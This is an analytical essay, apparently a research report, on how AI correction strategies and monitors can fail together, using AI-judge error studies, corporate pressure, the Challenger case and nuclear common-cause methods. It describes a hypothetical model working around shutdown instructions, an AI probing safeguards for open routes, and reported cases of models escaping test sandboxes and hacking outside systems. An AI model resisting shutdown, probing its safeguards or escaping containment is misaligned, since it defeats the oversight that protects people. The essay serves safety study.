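Two models agreed more when they came from the same company or when both were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company adds only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard. On the larger leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points and sharing a company adds about 7.

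This measure leaves out how often two models are both wrong, which matters more for the correction strategies. If two monitors both miss a flaw, the flaw gets through whether or not they misread it in the same way.

### Similar models or hard questions?

As models become more capable, their errors can become more correlated with each other even if the models have not become more alike. Suppose that 10% of questions are hard, and that every model gets half of the hard ones wrong. Weak models also get 30% of the easy questions wrong, while strong models get only 1% wrong. Within each kind of question, models of the same strength fail independently.

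| | Each model is wrong | Two models are both wrong | Phi correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 32% | 10.6% | 0.02 |
| Strong models | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0.39 |

The strong models' errors are far more correlated because nearly all of their remaining errors are on hard questions. But two strong models are both wrong about a quarter as often as two weak ones, so correlation can rise while the risk of joint failure falls. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, similarly assumes that growing capability removes separate errors faster than shared ones.

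Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how far question difficulty explains the earlier findings. They reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. Most excess correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues then found a reason to distrust that result. Like Yang's measure based on AI judges, the method estimates difficulty from the models, so it can count a shared blind spot as difficulty. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared almost unrelated, but the estimated correlation among them rose as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell whether the models on that leaderboard are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect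 their dependence. They also prove that for any pattern of joint errors, some assignment of difficulties makes the models look independent.

In an earlier, simpler check, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. Jo and colleagues' results make that conclusion less certain. The cause matters for predicting whether the next generation of models will be more closely linked.

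### What happened with more capable judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of joint failures at different levels of capability. Its AI judges chose the better of two answers, so two judges who were both wrong had made the same mistake. One group consisted of five small models with public weights, and the other of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Both groups judged 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a general benchmark, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training.

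The phi formula turns their average error rates and correlations into approximate rates of joint error:

| Judges and dataset | Average error rate | Correlation between errors | Two judges both wrong | Same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, general | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 12% |
| Leading models, general | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Small models, safety | 35% | 0.29 | 19% | 12% |
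| Leading models, safety | 29% | 0.60 | 21% | 8% |

On the general benchmark, the leading models' errors were much more closely linked than the small models' errors, but two leading models were still both wrong less than a third as often as two small ones. On the safety dataset, the leading models' errors were still closely linked and most of their accuracy advantage was gone, so two leading models were both wrong about as often as two small ones. The majority answer of the three leading models was 68% accurate, below their individual average of 71%. This is the most worrying result in the comparison for anyone who hopes that better models will make better safety checks, though it comes from one dataset and 300 pairs.

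Hossain and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the high correlation between the leading models, but its cause remains unknown. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the small models, left the correlation almost unchanged on the general benchmark. Training small models on preferences slightly lowered the correlation between them, from 0.174 to 0.153, so preference training alone doesn't seem to explain the leading models' high correlation.

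Other work from 2026 suggests that high correlation isn't limited to the most capable models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These figures aren't comparable with the phi correlations in the table, because they also reflect the size and direction of each error.

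Correlation between pairs of models may understate how often a large group of models all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models of widely varying strength, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a Gaussian copula fitted to pairs of models, though the ratio is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems.

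Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that more accurate models share a larger fraction of their errors, and weaker evidence that the models themselves are converging. All of them examine models' answers to questions. None measures how often staged scaling or reversibility fails once a system has resisted correction, and that rate can't be inferred directly from trends in models' errors.

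### How defenders might keep up

The search example left out some advantages that defenders have. Advocates of layered safety argue that an AI system can't know in advance which safeguards it faces, and that probing them would set off alarms. Suppose each unsuccessful probe carries a 5% chance of detection, and detection ends the attempt. With 1.07% of routes open, a system that kept probing would have about an 18% chance of finding an open one before it was caught, instead of near certainty. If each unsuccessful probe carried a 50% chance of detection, its chance of success would be about 2%. Some safeguards also limit how much the system can search, for instance by restricting its computing power.

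This is a strong reply as long as the secrecy holds. A system that has read published descriptions of the safeguards, or helped write them, has less need to probe them. The alarm also has to work when the other strategies are failing, so it can't depend on the monitor they use.

More capable tools can also strengthen other kinds of checks. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. He argues that program analysers and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the types of flaw they cover. AI could make these checks cheaper to build, and a proof-checking program applies the same rules whichever model wrote the proof.

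Even a weaker model can help as a second check. In Hossain and colleagues' general benchmark, errors by leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.44 among the six leading models they tested. By the phi formula, two leading models are both wrong on about 5.5% of pairs, while a leading model and a small one are both wrong on about 4.8%, even though the small model alone is wrong three times as often as a leading one. But a small model that is wrong a third of the time would also raise many false alarms, so a developer might not accept it.

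Developers could also choose models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's, controlling for the characters each model uses. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, with capability held fixed, pairs whose text had less in common shared fewer errors. The association was modest (rank correlation −0.22), and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

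If capability rises gradually, as Christiano expects, developers should see each strategy's failure rate climbing in time to adjust. They may not notice growing dependence between the strategies in time, because it takes longer to detect. To have about an 80% chance of telling a staging term of 18% from one of 10%, a developer would need to see about 100 failures of corrigibility. At a 10% failure rate, that takes about 1,000 demands, and the system would have to stay much the same throughout.

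### Could protection make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that safety measures may increase the danger from AI. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her grip and let her climb higher, where a fall would do more harm, so nobody should give her any. The argument applies to AI if AI systems will eventually fail, failure does more harm when a system is more powerful, and safety measures postpone failure until systems are more powerful.

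Better protection at lower capability levels can increase expected harm if disaster is certain at the highest level. Suppose developers take AI through four levels of capability, where a disaster would do 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units of harm, and development stops permanently after any disaster. If disaster is certain at the fourth level, expected harm is about 140 units when combined protection fails half the time at each earlier level. It rises to about 738 units when protection fails only 10% of the time, because development usually reaches the fourth level.

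If protection can also work at the fourth level, the results change:

| How often the combined protection fails | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 50% at every level | 78 |
| 10% at every level | 82 |
| 1% at every level | 11 |
| 1% at the first three levels, 73% at the fourth | 709 |

Moderate protection is then no better than poor protection, but very good protection is much better than either. Growing dependence could produce the case in the last row. The 73% comes from the earlier example of extreme conditions, in which each strategy failed 90% of the time. If strategies work well together on weak systems but fail together on strong ones, they would prevent the small disasters but not the large one.

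Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider several replies, including optimism about avoiding failure and attempts to limit its harm, and find obstacles to each. Their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but the assumptions are doubtful. Nobody has established that failure is certain, and an early disaster might not make people stop, in which case allowing it would achieve nothing.

Of the three strategies, corrigibility and reversibility are the most like chalk, because they make it safer to continue and so may encourage a developer to do so. Staged scaling is less like chalk because it can stop the climb, if the check before the most dangerous step doesn't share the other strategies' weaknesses and the developer acts on the result.

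## Can a developer's own decisions defeat several strategies at once?

The same people at a company usually decide whether to act on a staged check, how much to spend on corrigibility, and whether to withdraw a product. All three strategies then depend on the same leaders, budget and deadlines, which makes the company a coupling factor.

### How one deadline reaches all three strategies

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in twelve weeks. A rival announces that it will release a similar model in six, and the developer's leaders bring their own date forward to match.

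In a few tests, the new model has worked around an instruction to shut down. Proper retraining would take a month and use computing power that the product team also needs, so the leaders weaken corrigibility by approving a quick fix that stops the behaviour only in the tests that revealed it. The staged check then gives an ambiguous result. Three more weeks of testing would settle it, but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, so the leaders allow the release. The staff responsible for withdrawal want to rehearse by returning every customer to the old model for a day, but the leaders postpone this because they have promised uninterrupted service. If a serious flaw appears after release, withdrawing the model would send those customers to the rival, so the original pressure affects that decision too.

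Each decision is defensible by itself, partly because the leaders can point to the other two strategies as backup. The combined effect depends on how often such pressure arises and how much it weakens each strategy. Suppose the developer is under heavy pressure on 20% of demands, and each strategy fails on 30% of those demands and 5% of the rest. Each strategy then fails on 10% of demands overall, as in the running example. All three fail together on 0.55% of demands (0.2 × 0.30³ + 0.8 × 0.05³), more than five times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent. More thorough tests of the AI system would not reveal this cause, because it lies in the company.

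The same link can also help, because leaders may spend more on all three strategies at once after a public accident. But in this example, 98% of the disasters happen in the 20% of demands that arise under pressure.

### Three ways a backup can backfire

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could produce less security. He gave three reasons:

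- Common-mode failure: an added guard can defeat the others, for instance by helping thieves from the inside.
- Shirking: guards take less care when they think a colleague will catch what they miss.
- Overcompensation: managers who feel better protected take more risks.

The evidence for these effects is suggestive. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its owners added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the reasoning is coherent, but not that real guards behave this way. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes other ways a larger force could weaken security, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team. He reports some evidence, from interviews with guards and other sources, that the effects he describes occurred at some US nuclear plants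 after regulators ordered more security. Bunn notes, and Sagan accepts, that these arguments prove only that the size of the force needs careful thought. Extra guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

Suppose the team behind each of three correction strategies relaxes because the other two exist, and each strategy's failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%. If the failures are independent, all three strategies fail together on 0.8% of demands, up from 0.1%. That is still far better than a single careful strategy that fails on 10% of demands. Reduced effort would have to raise each failure rate above 46% before the three independent strategies became worse than that single one.

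Overcompensation is more dangerous, because a developer's willingness to take risks depends on how much protection it believes it has. With three strategies and a β of 10%, the combined failure rate is 1.07%. A developer that believes the product rule's 0.1% might think it safe to take on ten times as many dangerous demands as it would with one strategy. It would expect its total risk to fall to a tenth, but the expected number of disasters would rise slightly, because ten times 1.07% is more than the 10% failure rate of one strategy.

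### How warnings became normal at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first, but NASA had recognised by 1982 that the joint could flex and stop the second ring from sealing.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) examines how NASA came to launch with seals it knew were imperfect. Engineers had added a heat-resistant putty, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". Some engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, but they didn't have enough data to persuade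 the managers.

Each time, engineers saw a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, a review examined the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Reviewers then compared the next anomaly with what the previous review had accepted, instead of with the original standard. If a review board begins by accepting a 1% chance of failure, and each of ten later reviews multiplies the accepted chance by 1.25, the board ends up accepting 9.3% without ever approving a large change.

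Commercial pressure is only one danger. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, Vaughan points to two causes besides the launch schedule. Groups kept their knowledge to themselves, and people explained away unwelcome test results. NASA was a government agency with no rival selling a similar shuttle, so removing competition from AI would not by itself prevent the same drift.

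The lesson also didn't last. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. Foam may have come loose on every earlier mission, and engineers and managers were again treating this as normal.

A board that approves corrigibility training, staged checks and withdrawal plans could let the standards for all three slip in this way. It is harder to estimate how often this happens, because both shuttle cases became famous after an accident. Other organisations may have accepted similar anomalies without harm, or corrected them in time, and drawn less attention.

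### The reply from high-reliability research

Starting in the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. Their cases included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They attributed the good records to leaders who put safety first, constant practice, backups among people as well as equipment, and a willingness to let whoever is closest to a problem decide. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt landings if they see something wrong on the deck.

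If they are right, one organisation can run several layers of protection well, and its shared culture can strengthen all of them. Sagan examined this view in an earlier book on American nuclear forces, *The Limits of Safety*. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concludes that the military controlled these weapons worse than people had known, but better than anyone should have expected. He attributes the problems to inherent limits on organisational safety, not to incompetence. The passage gives both sides some support.

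AI developers can copy some of the carrier crews' habits by rehearsing withdrawals and giving junior staff the power to stop a training run. But a crew lands aircraft thousands of times and sees each result within seconds, whereas a developer may not get a second try at the most dangerous step. A developer can also lose customers by pausing, a risk a navy doesn't face when one of its ships suspends landings.

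### A pledge that depended on competitors

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was a form of staged scaling that required stricter safeguards if a model passed certain capability levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the trigger as binary, since the company would stop training a model beyond a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge in February 2026.

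Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its safety policy: tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could easily meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic said it had added the stricter safeguards in the ambiguous cases, which is the opposite of what NASA did with its O-rings. But one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

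Under such a rule, one developer's release can remove another developer's reason to stop. Competition then links the staged checks of different companies as well as the strategies within each company.

Defenders of the change make two good points. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence that seems to come from inside the company, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, including in response to competitors who made no similar commitments. If so, the earlier pledge protected people less than it appeared to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, though it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

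This is strong evidence that commercial pressure can influence the decision to halt, because someone inside the company said so. It is weaker evidence of a joint failure, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, and nothing in the change shows that corrigibility or reversibility weakened at the same time.

### One contractor and four developers

Developers also share outside suppliers. Irregular, for example, runs simulations to test whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In August 2026 Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during such a test. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic, which had told its model Claude that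 it had no internet access, attributed its own three breaches to a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI's models reached the internet in the same Irregular evaluation, according to a person familiar with the matter.

Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had also accessed the internet and hacked other companies' systems during a security test (MediaPost, *Google Confirms AI Model Hacked Companies In Cybersecurity Tests*, 2026). According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular regards the breaches at all four developers as one issue and told them about it in late July. The developers disclosed the breaches separately, Google last. In August, an Irregular spokesperson declined to go into detail when asked whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were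 more*, 2026).

It makes more sense to attribute the four breaches to one shared cause than to separate carelessness at each developer. A fault in a written maintenance procedure similarly affects every crew that follows it. The links between developers matter because a careful developer can't compensate for a flaw in a test that its competitors also rely on.

Irregular made the mistake and was also the company that told Meta about the breach. If the same flaw in the test environment had hidden the breach from Irregular, Meta might not have found out. A staged check caused harm that it was supposed to help prevent, but the three correction strategies did not all fail, and nobody suggests that the models were resisting correction.

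### When developers did stop

In 2026 developers also halted work despite the expense and delay. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training runs and evaluations then resumed, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

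In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that the teams of agents OpenAI uses to test its containment found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI also barred internet access for training its most advanced models.

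Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised. OpenAI's decision is the best evidence against the claim that developers always yield to commercial pressure, because the company tested the model before release and gave up a product.

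The pauses are weaker evidence because they followed incidents in which models had already gone beyond their limits, and the September incident came only weeks after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI also decided for itself when its repairs were good enough.

Four halts don't rule out frequent lapses either. A developer that ignored a quarter of its warnings would still act on four in a row about 30% of the time. The public also hears mostly about the times a company stopped, because cases where it saw a warning and carried on can stay private unless something goes wrong or an outsider is present.

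### Can outside evaluators break the link?

An outsider can find a flaw, publish it or order a halt, and these powers affect the combined risk very differently. In the pressure example, staged scaling fails 30% of the time under pressure and 5% otherwise. Suppose the checks miss the flaw 5% of the time with or without pressure, and the remaining failures happen because leaders under pressure override 26% of warnings. The failure rates for corrigibility and reversibility stay the same as before.

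| Who acts on a warning | Staging fails under pressure | All three strategies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders decide in private | 30% | 0.55% |
| Outsiders publish it, and leaders override half as many | 17.5% | 0.33% |
| Outsiders can order a halt | 5% | 0.10% |

In this example, an outsider who repeats a warning the company already has does not help. Publishing the warning helps if it makes leaders less willing to override it, and the power to halt helps most. Even with that power, the probability of joint failure is twice what it would be if the failures were independent, because the same pressure still affects both corrigibility and reversibility.

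Outside evaluators have recently moved closer to the middle row. In June METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the withheld text. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has more limited access and needs approval to publish.

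Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that the bank did not choose, whereas AI developers select their own evaluators. Before Anthropic announced the details, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

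The criticism about revocable authority seems the most serious. If a developer can end the arrangement, it is most likely to do so when a warning would hurt it most, and the situation in the middle row of the table then reverts to the one in the top row. Public commitments make ending the arrangement more embarrassing but do not prevent it. The objection about social ties is harder to assess, though the right to publish against the company's wishes partly answers it.

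Payment creates a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A nonprofit such as METR fits that standard better than a commercial tester whose customers are the developers it tests. But even when evaluators are financially independent, the developer still controls what they see. Anthropic withholds model architecture, partly because evaluators may also work with other companies, so evaluators can't assess a danger that lies in the architecture.

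Evaluators also need staff to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. They told the Wall Street Journal, in an article Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they had raised concerns about designs that could make AI systems harder to understand. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. One of them, Jasmine Wang, worries that employees will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Whichever account is right, outside checks would be less useful if employees were afraid to talk, and the developer's management would again be the cause.

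Later in October, OpenAI disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, assessed its safety systems from the inside. They found several new vulnerabilities, so outsiders can find problems that a company's own staff miss. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. METR has now worked inside both companies, so any blind spot in its methods could affect both, as Irregular's misconfiguration affected four developers. Using different evaluators at different companies would reduce that risk.

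State law could in principle supply what private agreements lack. Anthropic describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. WXXI News reports that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A duty to publish makes it harder for a company to abandon a standard quietly, which counters the slow drift that Vaughan described, but it does not by itself let an outsider halt a release. An evaluator would come closer to the bottom row of the table if a public body appointed it, a levy on all developers paid for it, and no developer could dismiss it.

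## How can dependence be estimated from very few failures?

An outside evaluator with the power to halt a release would need to estimate how often the three correction strategies fail together. The estimate would probably have to come from a record with no joint failures, and such a record is compatible with a higher rate of joint failure than one might expect.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer has faced 300 demands. Corrigibility failed on 30 of them, and staged scaling held on all 30. The staging term in the chain rule, P(S given C), could still be well above zero. If its true value is q, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − q)³⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest value of q that remains plausible:

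q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

When no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 demands without a joint failure are still compatible with a joint failure rate of about 1%. If corrigibility failed on 30 of those demands, the same rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on how often the other strategy fails when corrigibility does. Multiplying that by corrigibility's own 10% failure rate gives the same 1% bound on joint failure.

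In the running example, the staging term would be 10% if the strategies were independent. Thirty successes out of thirty are therefore only just enough to show that staged scaling does as well as independence predicts, and a single failure would raise the bound to about 15%. The record contains no information about the reversal term, because corrigibility and staged scaling never failed together.

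The next table gives the chance that 300 demands would pass without all three strategies failing at once, for four of the earlier examples.

| Pattern of failures | All three fail, per demand | Chance of a clean record over 300 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10% | 74% |
| Beta-binomial model, phi = 0.09 | 0.45% | 26% |
| Beta-factor model, β = 10% | 1.07% | 4% |
| Hidden flaw, with a separate 10% chance on each demand | 3.4% | below 0.01% |

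A clean record would be fairly good evidence against the last two. But if the hidden flaw is either present on every demand or absent from all of them, the chance of a clean record is about 89%, and the record provides little evidence about the next generation of systems, which may have the flaw.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Very rare failures are hard to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers software for uses such as flight control, where the target can be less than one failure in a billion hours. One copy would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and a thousand copies running at once would take more than a century.

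Testers can measure each version of a redundant system separately, but multiplying the failure rates gives the joint rate only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence at very low failure rates takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system. The same holds for AI correction strategies. If three strategies each fail 1% of the time, a few hundred trials can roughly confirm each rate, and multiplying them gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. Confirming that joint rate directly would take about 3 million trials without a joint failure.

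Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, use Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new evidence. A tester who starts with no strong opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it roughly an even chance of running another 1,000 hours. To be much more confident than that, the tester must have had good reasons before the test began.

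AI needs less testing because nobody needs to show a failure rate of one in a billion. About 3,000 demands without a joint failure would support a claim that the combined failure rate is below 0.1%. The harder part is obtaining trials that resemble the demands that matter.

### How nuclear engineers code events

Nuclear engineers also see few joint failures, so they get more information from each one and use data from other plants. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause events at US plants, with some data from as far back as 1980. Their analysts read the plants' reports to the regulator and the industry's own equipment records. An event qualifies if two or more parts of one system failed or deteriorated close together in time from a shared cause other than the failure of equipment outside the parts' defined boundary.

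Often some of the parts still worked, though badly. The NRC's coding guide therefore gives each part a degradation value of 1 for outright failure, 0.5 for a degraded part and 0.1 for a fault that was only beginning. The coder treats these values as probabilities and calculates how likely it was that one, two or three parts had in effect failed. The resulting list of probabilities is called an impact vector.

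Suppose one of three pumps failed, a second was degraded and a third had an early fault, and these count as failures with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The chance that all three count as failed is 1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The chance of exactly two is 0.50 and of exactly one is 0.45. The event adds these chances to the counts of triple, double and single failures, and the alpha factors come from the totals.

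Coders also apply a timing factor of 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0, depending on how close together the failures were, and a similar factor for how confident they are that the cause was shared. If the combined factor is 0.5, half of the event counts as shared and the other half as separate failures.

Partial credit is valuable because complete failures of a whole group are rare. It also means that much of the data consists of coders' judgements about parts that did not fail.

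### Borrowing from other plants

Even with partial credit, many types of equipment have no shared failures on record. Analysts therefore start from a prior distribution pooled across plants and types of equipment, and adjust it as data come in. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory updated this pooled prior in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) combined the updated prior with plant data from 2006 to 2020 in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*.

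For a group of two parts, the prior has the same effect as a record of about 23 failure events, of which 0.47 disabled both parts. The estimate is then

α₂ = (0.47 + shared events) / (22.9 + all failure events)

Three types of pump, none of which had a shared failure to start in that period, show how it works:

| Pumps | Separate failures | Estimated share of failure events that disable both |
|---|---|---|
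| Emergency feedwater, turbine-driven | 0 | 2.05% |
| Main feedwater, turbine-driven | 5 | 1.68% |
| Motor-driven, normally running | 84 | 0.44% |

The figure in the top row comes entirely from other equipment and is very uncertain. The middle 90% of the prior distribution runs from below 0.01% to about 8%, which corresponds to a beta factor between almost zero and about 15%.

For groups of three parts, Ma and Kvarfordt report that on average 1.44% of failure events disable exactly two parts and 0.47% disable all three. If the correction strategies shared failures to the same degree, and each failed on 10% of demands, all three would fail together on about 0.27% of demands. If the share of triple events were at the upper end of its range, 2.2%, the figure would be 0.74%. Nobody has shown that AI safeguards share failures to the same degree as pumps and valves.

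The pooled values are also less stable than their apparent precision suggests. They are about half the values analysts derived from 1991–2005 data. Ma and colleagues report that the prior averages for pumps and generators are about 40% to 70% below the pooled ones, while those for strainers are about two to three times higher. They prefer a separate prior for each type of equipment and plan to use these priors in the update scheduled for 2026. An analyst choosing a prior for AI would have to decide whether a safeguard is more like a pump, which usually fails independently, or a strainer, which debris can block at the same time as neighbouring strainers.

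The estimate also depends on the testing schedule. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give one formula for parts tested together and another for parts tested on different days. With the same alpha factors, the formula for parts tested together gives about three times the probability of losing all three parts, because testing on different days provides three chances to detect a shared fault. Developers who rehearse corrigibility, staged checks and withdrawal separately would need to decide which formula applies.

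### What a near-miss counts for

The NRC also learns from events in which a plant lost some of its protection but came to no harm. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, estimates how likely each such event was to lead to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it was at least one in a thousand.

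The calculation needs a rule for equipment that worked. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains the rule analysts use in a related programme for grading safety lapses at plants. They keep every observed failure as a failure but treat each success as a matter of chance, so a backup generator that started when needed keeps its ordinary probability of failing. Without this rule, the calculated risk of every event that stopped short of core damage would be zero.

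Plant operators have often argued that a particular failure was independent, usually by testing the backup or by showing that it lacked the faulty part. The NRC gives neither argument much weight, because a shared cause can produce different faults in different components. For example, poor control of procedures could leave one valve with a wrongly set switch and a second valve with a correct switch but wrongly installed packing. The NRC therefore defines the cause broadly, as "inadequate procedure control" instead of a wrong switch setting, and uses the alpha factors to calculate the chance that the second valve would have failed too.

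*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to treat the remaining parts after one fails. Suppose two parts each fail 1% of the time, and 4% of each part's failures have a cause that also disables the other. After one part fails, the other's chance of failure stays at 1% if the analyst rules out a shared cause. It rises to about 5% if the cause might be shared, and to 100% if the analyst assumes that it was.

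Bäckström and colleagues, who work for a company that makes risk software, are more willing than the NRC to count a success as evidence against a shared cause. Their tool for monitoring a running plant excludes a shared cause once staff record that they have tested the related parts. This difference is reasonable because the staff need to know whether the second pump works today, while the NRC wants to know how dangerous the lapse was. After one correction strategy fails, a developer could likewise test the other two to decide whether to keep a system running, but passing those tests would not show that the cause could not have affected them.

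### Criticism of the method

Plant operators also object that the alpha-factor model pools all causes, so an analyst assessing a humidity failure uses data that include design errors. Separate alpha factors for each cause would address this objection, but Ma and colleagues now recommend the equipment-specific priors instead, partly because the cause categories are often a poor match for the lapses being assessed.

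Wishart and colleagues, who work for an electricity industry research institute and a reactor manufacturer, find problems in how failures are coded. Coders can enter only one cause for each event, although failures usually have several. When a worn part fails because nobody replaced it, the cause could be coded as age or maintenance. The records are also inconsistent. In one case, the entry for a shared event lists a construction or installation error as the cause, while the entries for the two failures that make it up both list an inadequate procedure.

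People disagree about what counts as a failure. Of the 164 common-cause events from 2006 to 2020, 53 involved equipment whose settings had drifted outside the permitted range, and Wishart and colleagues question whether such events belong in the database. Splitting the data by cause makes the estimates even less certain. In about 5% of the resulting entries, the plausible upper value is more than 10,000 times the middle value.

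They suggest letting coders divide an event among causes, for instance half to wear and half to maintenance. That seems sensible, though it would require recoding the whole database. Their employers' industry would benefit from lower risk estimates, but anyone with access to the records can check their objections to the coding.

### One AI near-miss, coded twice

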